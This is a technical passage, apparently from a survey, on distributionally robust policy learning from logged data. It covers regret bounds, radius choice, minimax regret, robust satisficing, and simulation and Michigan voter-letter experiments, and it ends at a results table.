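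Wang and colleagues' upper bound is smaller by a logarithmic factor than Mu and colleagues' earlier bound for finitely many covariate values. The newer bound holds only when $n$ is large enough, and Wang and colleagues don't say how large. Its constant grows exponentially as the smallest $\alpha(x)$ approaches zero, so a few people whose highest loss is very common could make the constant very large.

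Their lower bound uses the Natarajan dimension $D_N$, which extends the VC dimension to more than two actions. For radii up to 0.2 and large enough $n$ and $D_N$, it is

$$\frac1{120}\sqrt{\frac{D_N}{n\,\eta}}.$$

The lower bound matches the upper bound in $n$ and, apart from a logarithmic factor, in the size of the class. The lower bound has the overlap $\eta$ in its denominator, so weak overlap makes learning harder for every method. Reducing $\eta$ from 0.2 to 0.05 doubles the lower bound but quadruples the explicit factor $1/\eta$ in the upper bound, so the exact effect of weak overlap is still unknown.

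Mandal covers three divergences with one theorem. Its constant grows like $e^\delta$ for KL and $\sqrt{3+2\delta}$ for chi-squared, and is inversely proportional to the worst-off share for CVaR. The proof relies on the lemma about Mandal's scores, which is flawed because it ignores the noise in individual outcomes. The rate with $d$ parameters also assumes that each person's treatment probability changes smoothly with the policy's parameters. The threshold rules and decision trees in Mandal's experiments violate this assumption because a person's action jumps between 0 and 1.

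### Faster learning when near-ties are rare

The lower bounds come from problems where the actions are nearly tied. Mandal considers what happens when few people are close to a tie, an idea that Kitagawa and Tetenov applied to ordinary policy learning in 2018. Let $\tau(x)$ be the effect of treatment on the loss of people with covariates $x$. The margin condition is

$$P\big(|\tau(X)|\le s\big) \le \left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0\le s\le s_0,$$

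for some positive $s_0$ and $\gamma$. The class must also contain the rule that picks the better action for every person. With $s_0 = 0.2$, at most 50% of people can have an effect of 0.1 or less in size when $\gamma = 1$, at most 25% when $\gamma = 2$, and at most 0.1% when $\gamma = 10$.

In Mandal's simulated Riverside County, the effect of training changes sign at about 11 years of schooling. About 3% of people have an effect within 0.01 of zero, and about 32% within 0.1. The share of people within a given distance of zero is roughly proportional to that distance, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$.

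Rare near-ties speed up learning in two ways. First, a policy with low regret must agree with the best rule on nearly everyone. Suppose it disagrees for a share $D$ of people. The cheapest mistakes are on people with the smallest effects, but the margin condition limits how many of them there are, so the regret is at least of order $D^{(1+\gamma)/\gamma}$. Second, two policies that agree on nearly everyone are easy to compare, because the noise in their comparison comes mainly from the people on whom they differ and is of order $\sqrt{D/n}$. The learned policy's regret cannot be much larger than this noise. Combining the two gives

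$$D \lesssim n^{-\gamma/(2+\gamma)}, \qquad \text{regret} \lesssim n^{-(1+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)}.$$

Mandal's theorem for KL gives this rate up to logarithmic factors, plus the product of the nuisance errors. Ignoring the logarithms, the table shows how much more data an analyst needs to cut the main term to a tenth of its size.

| Margin parameter γ | Exponent of $1/n$ | Data needed for a tenth of the regret |
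|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1/2 | 100 times as much |
| 1 | 2/3 | 32 times |
| 2 | 3/4 | 22 times |
| 10 | 11/12 | 12 times |
| Very large | 1 | 10 times |

The robust problem also requires estimating the dual variables. Mandal points out that estimating them and choosing the policy on the same records can cause a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$, which would cancel the gain. The proposed algorithm therefore estimates the dual variables for each policy on one part of the log and compares policies on another. Errors in the dual variables can only overstate a policy's worst-case loss, which is harmless for a bad policy. For the best policy, the overstatement is only of order $\log n/n$. However, the theorem assumes that $\alpha$ stays away from zero, and the flatness of the dual at its minimum then suggests that the bias is of order $1/n$ even without the extra split.

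A fast rate also requires more accurate estimates of the nuisance functions. With $\gamma = 2$, the product of their errors must shrink like $n^{-3/4}$, so two equally accurate estimates each need a rate of $n^{-3/8}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/4}$. Known propensities remove this requirement. For chi-squared, Mandal proves the fast rate only at small radii. The proof does not work for CVaR, whose dual is neither smooth nor sharply curved near its optimum. The KL result has both weaknesses of Mandal's first theorem, so its proof is incomplete when individual outcomes are noisy.

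Fast rates are consistent with the $1/\sqrt n$ lower bounds because, once $n$ is large enough, the margin condition excludes the hard problems used to prove those bounds. The proofs use a different problem for each number of records $n$, with effects of about $1/\sqrt n$, so the actions become more nearly tied as $n$ grows. The margin condition fixes $s_0$ and $\gamma$ in advance and allows at most a share $(1/(s_0\sqrt n))^\gamma$ of people to be within $1/\sqrt n$ of a tie. With $s_0 = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$, that limit is 5% at 10,000 records, but the share is 100% if everyone's effect is at most $1/\sqrt n$ in size.

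## What the guarantee implies for a new distribution

Regret bounds compare a learned policy with the best one in its class. An office about to use the policy in a new county has a more basic concern, which is how high the loss could be there. Since the worst-case loss is a supremum, it gives a limit directly. For every deployment distribution $Q$ with $KL(Q\,\|\,P) \le \delta$,

$$E_Q[L(\pi)] \le R_\delta(\pi) \le \hat R_\delta(\pi) + \big|\hat R_\delta(\pi)-R_\delta(\pi)\big|.$$

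The estimated worst-case loss plus an allowance for estimation error is therefore a certificate for $\pi$, whether or not $\pi$ is the best policy. For action B, which loses 1 with probability 0.4, the worst-case loss at $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.622. With 1,000 logged records, half of which have a logged action that matches the policy's, the standard error is 0.022, and a one-sided 95% limit is $0.622 + 1.645\times0.022 \approx 0.658$. The allowance must be larger if the analyst chose the policy using the same records. The analyst can avoid the larger allowance by setting some records aside and evaluating only the chosen policy on them.

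The certificate gives an upper bound on expected loss but doesn't predict it. Action A, which always loses 0.5, has the smaller upper bound, but B is the better action in every population where B's bad outcome has a probability below 0.5.

### Beyond the radius

The bound does not collapse when the shift turns out larger than planned. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality behind the dual holds for every $Q$, with $\alpha\,KL(Q\,\|\,P)$ in the place of $\alpha\delta$. If $\alpha$ is the value that minimises the dual at radius $\delta$, it follows that

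$$E_Q[L(\pi)] \le R_\delta(\pi) + \alpha\big(KL(Q\,\|\,P)-\delta\big).$$

Each unit of extra divergence raises the bound by $\alpha$. For B at $\delta = 0.1$, $\alpha$ is 1.106, so at a divergence of 0.2 the bound is $0.622 + 1.106\times0.1 \approx 0.733$. The true worst case at that divergence is about 0.713.

| Actual divergence | Bound from δ = 0.1 | Bound from δ = 0.5 | True worst case for B |
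|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.511 | 0.671 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | 0.567 | 0.692 | 0.557 |
| 0.1 | 0.622 | 0.713 | 0.622 |
| 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| 0.5 | 1.064 | 0.880 | 0.880 |

The bound is the tangent to the curve of worst-case loss against radius. The curve is concave because it is a minimum of straight lines in $\delta$, so the tangent never falls below it. Here, the bound loosens only slightly if the planned radius is wrong by a factor of two, but if it is wrong by a factor of five, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

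The bound still does not cover people of a kind that never occurs in training, but if they are few, a cap on the losses limits how much they can raise the expected loss. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the new population is of an unseen kind and the rest lies within the radius. The expected loss is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)R_\delta(\pi) + \varepsilon M$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. If 5% of the population is of an unseen kind, B's limit rises from 0.622 to 0.641.

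### Sampling error and shift need different radii

As in counterfactual risk minimisation, a radius that shrinks with the number of records $n$ guards against sampling error but not against shift. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) uses a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho/n$ around the sample. For bounded losses with enough spread, the worst-case mean loss over this ball is the sample mean plus a penalty of $\sqrt{2\rho\,s_n^2/n}$, where $s_n^2$ is the sample variance. With less spread, it can fall short of this sum by at most $2M\rho/n$.

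The certificate concerns the training population. With probability at least $1 - C_1e^{-\rho}$, the learned model's expected loss on that population is at most its worst-case loss on the sample plus $C_2\rho/n$, where $\rho$ sets the confidence level and the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the problem. When some model has both a low mean loss and a low variance, the method can learn faster than minimizing the average loss, and in one example the error shrinks like $\log n/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. In some classical estimation problems it does slightly worse, because the penalty adds a bias of order $\sqrt{\rho/n}$.

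The proof of the certificate uses the variance formula, which only has to control the averages of the losses, not the whole distribution. The certificate therefore does not require the ball to contain the training population, and usually the ball does not contain it. The ball contains only reweightings of the $n$ records, and a population with continuous covariates is at infinite divergence from any finite sample.

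The table compares the two kinds of radius for action B, with $\rho = 3$ and a sample mean of exactly 0.4. Both columns use the chi-squared ball.

| Records | Radius $3/n$ | Worst case for B, shrinking radius | Choice | Worst case for B, fixed radius 0.1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.520 | A | 0.619 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.438 | B | 0.619 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.401 | B | 0.619 | A |

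If the radius shrinks as $n$ grows, caution about sampling error favours A with 100 records. With 1,000, the analyst can be fairly sure that B has the lower mean, and the penalty no longer outweighs that difference. If the radius is fixed, A remains the choice however many records there are. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction, explaining that using a radius that decays with $n$ assumes the deployment population is unchanged. Good results with a radius of $3/n$ are therefore evidence about overfitting but provide little evidence about shift.

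### Bounds for a fixed tilt

With a fixed tilt $t$, the entropic risk $\rho_t$ gives a similar certificate, and what remains is the error in estimating $\rho_t$ from a sample. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, bound this error for losses between 0 and $M$. For $N$ candidate models, it is with 95% confidence at most

$$\frac{e^{tM}-1}{t}\sqrt{\frac{\log(40N)}{2n}}.$$

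With 1,000 models, 10,000 records and $M = 1$, the error is at most 0.037 at $t = 0.904$, the tilt that corresponds to a radius of 0.1 for B. At $t = 5$, it is at most 0.68, so strong tilts need far more data. The formula assumes that each record gives the loss of every model, as in supervised learning. Using logged decisions adds propensity weights, which widen the range of the terms and increase the error.

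Aminian and colleagues study a different gap, between the tilted risk of the sample and the ordinary mean loss of the same population. For positive tilts this adds the term $(e^{tM}-1)^2/(8t)$, which doesn't shrink with more data because a positive tilt overstates the mean by design. The term is also larger than necessary, since Hoeffding's lemma limits the overstatement to $tM^2/8$. At $t = M = 1$ that limit is 0.125, compared with 0.369 from their term. The whole bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ only if the tilt shrinks at least that fast, and the result then concerns only sampling error.

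Their main theorems allow unbounded losses and use negative tilts, which give high losses less weight. If the mean squared loss is at most $\kappa^2$ for every model in a finite set, a tilt of order $-1/\sqrt n$ gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, and weaker moment conditions give slower rates. Another theorem covers "distribution shift", but it assumes that the training records contain outliers and the deployment population does not. It supports ignoring extreme records, whereas worst-case learning gives them more weight.

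The guarantee under contamination is weak except when outliers are rare. Suppose $\kappa = 1$ for both populations, data are unlimited, the tilt is the best possible and the outliers look nothing like the clean records. The bound on the error is then about 1.14 with 10% outliers, although the mean loss cannot exceed 1, and about 0.30 with 1% outliers. The method does better in practice than the bound implies. In a logistic regression with 1,000 training records and 35% Gaussian outliers, choosing the tilt by minimising the bound reduced the loss on clean data from 0.30 to 0.20, averaged over three runs. The best tilt in a grid search reached 0.16.

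### Binary losses make the robust and ordinary policies coincide

For binary losses and a joint KL ball, Hu and Hong found that worst-case loss and average loss rank policies identically until the worst-case loss reaches 1, so they give no basis in this setting for the common hope that the policy with the lowest worst-case loss will generalise better to new populations.

The proof is short. Let $p$ be the probability that a policy has a loss of 1, and let $g(p)$ be its worst-case loss, the largest $q$ for which the divergence

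$$kl(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac qp + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

is at most $\delta$. Take a second policy with a higher probability $p' > p$, and suppose $g(p) < 1$. If $p' > g(p)$, then $g(p') \ge p' > g(p)$, since the worst case is never below the mean. Otherwise $p'$ lies between $p$ and $g(p)$. The derivative of $kl(q\,\|\,p)$ with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative when $p < q$, so moving from $p$ to $p'$ reduces the divergence:

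$$kl\big(g(p)\,\|\,p'\big) < kl\big(g(p)\,\|\,p\big) \le \delta.$$

This leaves room for a slightly larger $q$, so $g(p') > g(p)$ again.

The same holds in a log, because the self-normalised estimate is the exact worst case of a reweighted sample.

Hu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers, where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and for the whole family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. They also find that if the class contains every function, robust training with the usual smooth replacements for the 0/1 loss still gives the classifier that is most accurate on the training population, except possibly at covariate values to which the worst-case distribution gives no weight.

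For restricted classes they show that robust training amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. With KL this loss has a simple form. The robust gradient weights each record's gradient by $e^{\ell/\alpha}$, which is the direction one would get from minimising $e^{\ell/\alpha}$ itself. Let $\ell = \log(1+e^{-m})$ be the logistic loss, where the margin $m$ is positive when the classifier is right. Then

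$$e^{\ell/\alpha} = \big(1+e^{-m}\big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the exponential loss, apart from a constant. A mislabelled record with a margin of $-5$ gets about twice the weight of a borderline record in the training gradient under the logistic loss, and 148 times the weight under the exponential loss. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, but the target is still accuracy on the training population.

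Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained linear classifiers with a KL radius of 0.5 and measured the percentage of held-out examples they misclassified, over 50 random splits. The "group-robust" classifier protects only against changes in class proportions. The last three columns give the error under the worst such change at the same radius.

| Data set | Ordinary | KL-robust | Group-robust | Ordinary, worst class mix | KL-robust, worst class mix | Group-robust, worst class mix |
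|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

The KL-robust classifier made more mistakes on average than the ordinary one in all twelve of Hu and colleagues' comparisons. By the equivalence, its worst-case error over the joint KL ball was also higher, although robust training is supposed to reduce the worst case. The training minimised the worst-case smooth loss, which is different from the worst-case error. Hu and colleagues suggest that outliers caused the extra mistakes.

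### Where the equivalence fails

Hu and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier needs a structured uncertainty set, such as one that lets only the covariates or the mix of known groups change. For small chi-squared radii, the worst-case error over the mix of groups is the ordinary error plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the error across groups, so a classifier can lower it by spreading its mistakes evenly across groups. On the Adult dataset, the error under the worst class mix falls by 11 points, while the ordinary error rises by 3. Some gain is expected because training and evaluation use the same uncertainty set, but there is none on Satimage.

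The equivalence also fails when treatment itself adds a loss, even with a binary outcome and a joint ball. Suppose a treatment lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 0.10 to 0.05 but adds 0.07 to each person's loss. In the training population, the added loss exceeds the benefit of 0.05, so an ordinary method treats nobody. At $\delta = 0.1$, the worst-case probabilities are 0.257 without treatment and 0.173 with it. The benefit is now 0.084, which exceeds the added loss, so the robust method treats everyone. The choice changes because a shift can increase the probability of a rare bad outcome by a large factor but cannot change the fixed loss from treatment.

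The robust objective can also change which policy is chosen when losses take many values, as in the two-action example. This could happen if an analyst records weeks without work instead of employment at six months. Whether the resulting caution helps depends on where the high losses come from.

### Hard cases and noise

The worst-case distribution gives more weight to people with high losses, but a high loss does not mean that a better decision was available. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are so ill that their expected loss is 0.90 without a treatment and 0.91 with it. The treatment halves the other patients' expected loss, from 0.20 to 0.10. The hospital must treat everyone or no one, and only the mix of patients can change. In the worst mix at a radius of 0.5, about 95% of patients are very ill. The expected loss is then 0.871 if the hospital treats everyone and 0.866 if it treats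 no one, so the robust choice is to withhold the treatment. This avoids a 0.01 increase in loss for each very ill patient but gives up a 0.10 reduction for each of the others.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, observe that a plain worst case makes sense when all the populations are about equally difficult. When difficulty varies, they would subtract a calibration term $r_Q$ from each population's loss before taking the maximum. They show that if a model minimises the average loss over any mixture of the populations, some set of calibration terms also makes it a local solution of the robust problem. The mathematics does not determine which mixture is right, so part of the decision about whom to protect is implicit in the calibration terms, even when they are all zero.

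Their example is a linear classifier for a majority and a minority group. Ordinary training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly. Minimising the worse of the two error rates changed these figures to 83% and 82%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the groups and the harm from each mistake, neither of which is part of the objective.

### Minimax regret

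One natural calibration term is the lowest loss that any policy in the class could achieve in that population. The objective is then the largest regret, in the more demanding sense that Blanchet and colleagues mention:

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sup_Q\left\{E_Q[L(\pi)] - \min_{\pi'\in\Pi}E_Q[L(\pi')]\right\}.$$

In the hospital example, the regret is at most 0.005 if everyone is treated and up to 0.095 if no one is, so treating everyone is the better policy under this objective.

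*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with noise. The task is to predict a number with squared loss. In one population the number is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only permitted predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Prediction | Loss, constant population | Loss, noisy population | Largest loss | Largest regret |
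|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The noise adds 0.25 to every prediction's loss in the second population, so the largest loss occurs there. The worst-case method therefore picks 0.6, which lowers the loss in that population by 0.03 but raises it by 0.21 in the first. Regret removes the noise because it subtracts the lowest achievable loss in each population, which includes the same 0.25 in the second.

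For a finite set of reweightings with weights of at most $W$, bounded losses that vary smoothly with the prediction, and $n$ records, the method's regret is at most the smallest possible worst-case regret plus an error of order $W/\sqrt n$, simultaneously for every population in the set. With squared loss and a convex class of models, this error falls to order $W/n$ if some model has very low regret in every population. Under the same conditions, the worst-case loss of the ordinary robust method can still have an error of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, because the loss includes noise that regret removes. A scaled version divides each regret by a measure of how extreme the weights are, which gives tighter bounds for populations close to the training data.

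The algorithm requires more computation. It first finds the best model for each reweighting, then alternates between refitting a model and raising the weight of the populations where that model's regret is high. The theory suggests about $n^2$ rounds, each with a full refit, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of reweightings.

Minimax regret can also favour a bad compromise. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two populations. A second has a loss slightly above 0.5 in the first population and 0.4 in the second, and a third has losses of 0 and 1. Regret in the first population is measured against the third model's loss of 0, so the second model has a slightly larger maximum regret than the first. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model, whose loss in the second population is 0.9 rather than 0.4, for a very slightly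 lower loss in the first population. The worst-case method selects the second model.

With a joint KL ball, logged decisions are not enough to determine the largest regret. Its dual contains the average of $\exp\{(L(\pi)-L(\pi'))/\alpha\}$, which depends on both potential outcomes of the same person, and a log records only the outcome of the action taken. In classification, by contrast, one label is enough to compute the errors of both rules. Suppose each of two actions loses 1 with probability 0.5. At $\delta = 0.1$, the largest regret is 0 if the same people lose under both actions, 0.314 if the outcomes are independent, and 0.440 if exactly the opposite people lose, yet all three cases produce the same log. The problem does not arise if only the covariate distribution shifts, because the regret then depends only on average losses given the covariates.

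### Robust satisficing

A radius is hard to choose without knowing how far populations will shift. Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from a tolerable loss $\tau$ instead. The method selects the decision with the smallest constant $k$, called the fragility, such that the expected loss in every population exceeds $\tau$ by at most $k$ times that population's distance from the training data.

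With KL as the distance, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality turns the condition on all populations into a single one:

$$k\log E_P\big[e^{L(\pi)/k}\big] \le \tau.$$

The fragility is thus a dual variable $\alpha$ that the analyst sets indirectly by choosing an acceptable loss. In the two-action example, a target of 0.45 excludes A, and B meets it with a fragility of about 2.45. At a target of 0.5 or more, A meets the target with a fragility of zero and becomes the choice.

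Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse both approaches for the Wasserstein distance, using the distance moved rather than its square. They bound how much each method's loss in the deployment population exceeds that of the best decision for that population. Let $d$ be the distance between the training and deployment populations, $r$ the radius, and $s$ the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data. Every method's bound contains a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the difference between the lowest achievable losses in the two populations, but the remaining terms differ.

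| Method | Sensitivity to the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | $s\,d$ | 0 |
| Worst case within radius $r$ | $s\,(d-r)_+$ | Increase in the ordinary decision's loss from its mean to its worst case |
| Satisficing with target $\tau$ | $k\,d$ | $\tau$ minus the lowest average loss on the training data |

A radius removes the part of the distance that it covers, while satisficing reduces the rate at which the loss grows with distance. Each also increases another part of the bound. For a radius, this increase can be as large as $sr$, and the bound is then no better than that of ordinary learning.

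This happens in the example that Li, Mao and colleagues use. The loss is $|1-xz|$, the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the training data always have $z = 1$. For any radius below 1, the worst-case method chooses $x = 1$, as ordinary learning does. Satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses $x = 0.4$. If $z$ is 3 at deployment, the loss is 0.2 for satisficing and 2 for the other two methods. If no shift occurs and $z$ stays at 1, satisficing does worse, with a loss of 0.6 compared with 0 for the others.

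Which method has the smaller upper bound on loss depends on what the analyst knows about the shift. If the analyst knows its size but not its direction, a radius of that size covers the new population, and the worst-case method has the smaller bound in large samples. If the analyst knows the direction but underestimates the size, satisficing can have the smaller bound. A sufficient condition is that the assumed distance is at most $1-k/s$ times the true distance, which is half the true distance when $k$ is half of $s$. If the analyst gets the size right or overestimates it, the results don't determine which bound is smaller. The method with the smaller bound may still have the higher loss.

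In an inventory problem with rising demand, Li, Mao and colleagues found that satisficing had a lower total cost when early orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the planner overestimated the rise.

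## Choosing the radius, and tests under simulated and real shifts

The theory does not determine how large $\delta$ should be. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, so an analyst needs some information from outside the log. Mandal leaves how to choose the radius from data as an open problem. Blanchet and colleagues suggest either deciding how much performance to give up and taking the largest radius within that limit, or measuring how far past environments differed from one another.

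### A budget for lost performance

Let $R^*_\delta$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any policy in the class achieves at radius $\delta$. Blanchet and colleagues call the difference $R^*_\delta - R^*_0$ the price of robustness. The analyst computes this difference for a range of radii, decides how much extra loss per person to accept in exchange for protection against shifts, and picks the largest radius that stays within that limit. The calculation needs only the logged data.

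Most of this price may never fall due. If $\pi_\delta$ is the robust policy, the price splits into two parts:

$$R^*_\delta - R^*_0 = \big[R_\delta(\pi_\delta) - E_P[L(\pi_\delta)]\big] + \big[E_P[L(\pi_\delta)] - R^*_0\big].$$

The first part is the gap between a single policy's worst-case and ordinary loss. The second is the increase in average loss that an office accepts for robustness if the population stays the same. In the example where action A always loses 0.5 and action B loses 1 with probability 0.4, a budget of 0.05 permits a radius of about 0.005. The robust choice at that radius is still B, so the office's average loss doesn't rise, but it gains no protection. A budget of 0.1 permits every radius, because A's worst-case loss never exceeds 0.5. Choosing the budget here therefore means deciding whether to accept an average loss 0.1 higher to replace B with A.

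As long as the robust policy stays the same, the price is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the policy's loss. A budget of $b$ then permits a radius of about

$$\delta \approx \frac12\left(\frac b\sigma\right)^2.$$

A radius chosen this way depends on the spread of losses in the training population and on the office's tolerance, but not on how much populations differ. It reflects an attitude to risk, and the new population may well lie outside the radius. Blanchet and colleagues accept this, calling the selection of $\delta$ "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure".

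### Measuring past shifts

For a study of voters in Michigan, Blanchet and colleagues estimated $\delta$ from differences between cities. They drew 20% of the training cities at random, estimated the KL divergence of those cities from the other 80%, and repeated this 100 times. They used the chain rule to estimate the covariate and outcome parts of the divergence separately.

A single birth year that occurs only in the smaller group makes the estimated covariate divergence infinite, so the researchers merged birth years into five groups and household sizes into four, which together with sex gives 40 combinations. They computed one divergence for these combinations and another for six yes-or-no records of past voting, then added the two, reasoning that demographics and voting history are only weakly correlated. For the outcomes, they fitted a logistic regression of voting on the covariates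 in each group of cities and averaged the divergence between the fitted probabilities. About 90% of the resulting estimates were below 0.2.

The choice of categories affects the answer. Merging categories can only lower the true divergence, while finer categories add noise that raises the estimate. If two samples of $m$ and $n$ records come from the same population, their estimated divergence over $k$ well-filled categories still averages about

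$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac1m+\frac1n\right).$$

With 40 categories, 500 records from a new site and a very large log, this error is 0.039 even without any shift. The Michigan groups were large enough that the error was small.

A more serious problem is that the estimates compare about 20 pooled cities with 80 others, whereas the study deploys each policy in a single city. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of a pooled group is at most the weighted average of its members' divergences. The estimates therefore probably understate how far one city is from the rest.

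However, the worst-case loss of a policy depends only on the distribution of its loss, so the bound holds whenever the divergence between the new and old distributions of that loss is at most $\delta$, even if the total divergence is larger. Differences in age or sex that do not affect the loss increase only the total divergence. If turnout without a letter falls from 30% to 20%, for example, the divergence between the two turnout distributions is only 0.026, and a radius of 0.2 would cover a fall to 5%. An analyst with outcomes from several past environments could fix a policy, compare its losses across them and estimate the relevant divergence directly, which avoids the problem of many covariates.

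Either way, the method assumes that the next shift will resemble earlier ones. Blanchet and colleagues say it works well when the new environment differs from the old one in ways similar to how past environments differed from one another. Their 100 splits reshuffle the same cities in one state at one election, so the 90% figure describes variation between those cities. An analyst planning for a later election would need to know how turnout changes over time.

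### A simulation with a known answer

Before turning to real voters, Blanchet and colleagues tested their learner on simulated data with five covariates between −1 and 1 and three actions. Losses are normally distributed around the following means, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the first two covariates:

| Action | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.2\,x_1$ | 0.8 |
| 2 | Distance of $(x_1,x_2)$ from $(-0.5, 1)$, minus 1 | 0.2 |
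| 3 | Distance of $(x_1,x_2)$ from $(-0.5,-1)$, minus 1 | 0.4 |

The old decision-maker chose the action with the lowest mean loss 50% of the time when that was action 1, and 40% of the time otherwise. It chose the other two actions equally often.

With normal losses, the unrestricted robust rule has a simple form. The average of $e^{L/\alpha}$ for an action with mean $\mu_a(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$ is $e^{\mu_a(x)/\alpha + \sigma_a^2/(2\alpha^2)}$, so the rule picks the action with the lowest

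$$\mu_a(x) + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.64$, for example, this adds 0.5 to the loss of action 1, 0.031 to that of action 2 and 0.125 to that of action 3. The robust rule therefore uses action 2 more often than the ordinary rule. The boundaries between the best actions are curved, but the learners could use only linear rules, so neither could find the best policy exactly.

The researchers compared the robust linear rule, trained at a radius of 0.2, with an ordinary linear rule and with POEM, an earlier method that penalises variance in the weighted losses. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with new training and test data. The table gives the average worst-case loss at radius 0.2 on 2,500 test records, with rewards converted to losses.

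| Training records | Ordinary rule | POEM | Robust rule | Robust gain over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.0852 | −0.0621 | −0.0998 | 0.0146 |
| 1,000 | −0.1031 | −0.0858 | −0.1120 | 0.0089 |
| 1,500 | −0.1093 | −0.0972 | −0.1152 | 0.0059 |
| 2,000 | −0.1120 | −0.1013 | −0.1166 | 0.0046 |
| 2,500 | −0.1135 | −0.1057 | −0.1170 | 0.0035 |

The standard errors are between 0.0004 and 0.0014, so the gains are not due to chance. But they are small compared with how much the score varies from one log to another. At 500 records, the ordinary rule's score has a standard deviation of about 0.041 across runs, nearly three times the gain.

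The test metric favours the robust rule, which minimises the same quantity at the same radius in training. For a less circular metric, the researchers drew 100 test sets, shifted each in a random direction to a divergence of 0.2, and recorded each rule's highest average loss. The robust rule improved on the ordinary one by 0.0066 with 500 training records and by 0.0023 with 2,500.

Blanchet and colleagues then kept the training radius at 0.2 and varied the test radius, using 2,500 training records. The robust rule improved worst-case loss by 0.0023 at a test radius of 0.02, 0.0038 at 0.2 and 0.0045 at 0.4. They conclude that the method is insensitive to the choice of radius. But the gain at 0.02, where there is hardly any shift to guard against, is about 60% of the gain at 0.2, so much of the gain must come from something other than protection against shift.

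Blanchet and colleagues suggest that robust training reduces overfitting. The choice of baseline may also explain part of the gain. The ordinary rule minimises the plain propensity-weighted average, while the robust rule divides by the sum of the weights, which makes any search over policies more stable. The comparison includes no ordinary rule with normalised weights, so it cannot separate the benefit of robustness from that of normalisation. Both explanations are consistent with the gain shrinking as the log grows.

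### Voters in 101 Michigan cities

The voting study in *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* uses real outcomes and real differences between places. Before Michigan's primary election in August 2006, an experiment on social pressure randomly assigned households to get one of four letters or none. The data cover 180,002 voters, each from a different household, and include their year of birth, sex, household size, city and record of voting in six earlier elections.

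| Action | Content of the letter | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No letter | 10/18 | 0.30 |
| Civic | An appeal to civic duty | 2/18 | 0.32 |
| Monitored | Notice that researchers will see whether the person votes | 2/18 | 0.34 |
| Self History | The household's own voting records | 2/18 | 0.36 |
| Neighbors | The household's and the neighbours' voting records | 2/18 | 0.38 |

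If turnout were all that mattered, the best policy would presumably be to send everyone the Neighbors letter, which applies the most pressure. Blanchet and colleagues therefore gave each action a social cost close to its average turnout. The loss is this cost, minus 1 if the person votes. Any policy that gives everyone the same action then has an average loss near zero, and a policy can do better only by matching letters to people.

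The policies were decision trees with at most four leaves. For each of the 101 cities, the researchers trained one ordinary tree and four robust trees on the other 100 cities, then estimated each tree's average loss in the city left out. The table summarises the 101 estimates for each method. Higher percentiles mean higher losses, so about five cities have losses above the 95th percentile.

| Method | Mean loss | Standard deviation | 80th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Worst city |
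|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.0386 | 0.0991 | 0.0358 | 0.0686 | 0.1104 | 0.2844 |
| Robust, δ = 0.1 | −0.0458 | 0.0989 | 0.0223 | 0.0489 | 0.1007 | 0.2321 |
| Robust, δ = 0.2 | −0.0368 | 0.0895 | 0.0217 | 0.0518 | 0.0785 | 0.2314 |
| Robust, δ = 0.3 | −0.0397 | 0.0864 | 0.0190 | 0.0407 | 0.0677 | 0.2313 |
| Robust, δ = 0.4 | −0.0383 | 0.0863 | 0.0202 | 0.0429 | 0.0677 | 0.2312 |

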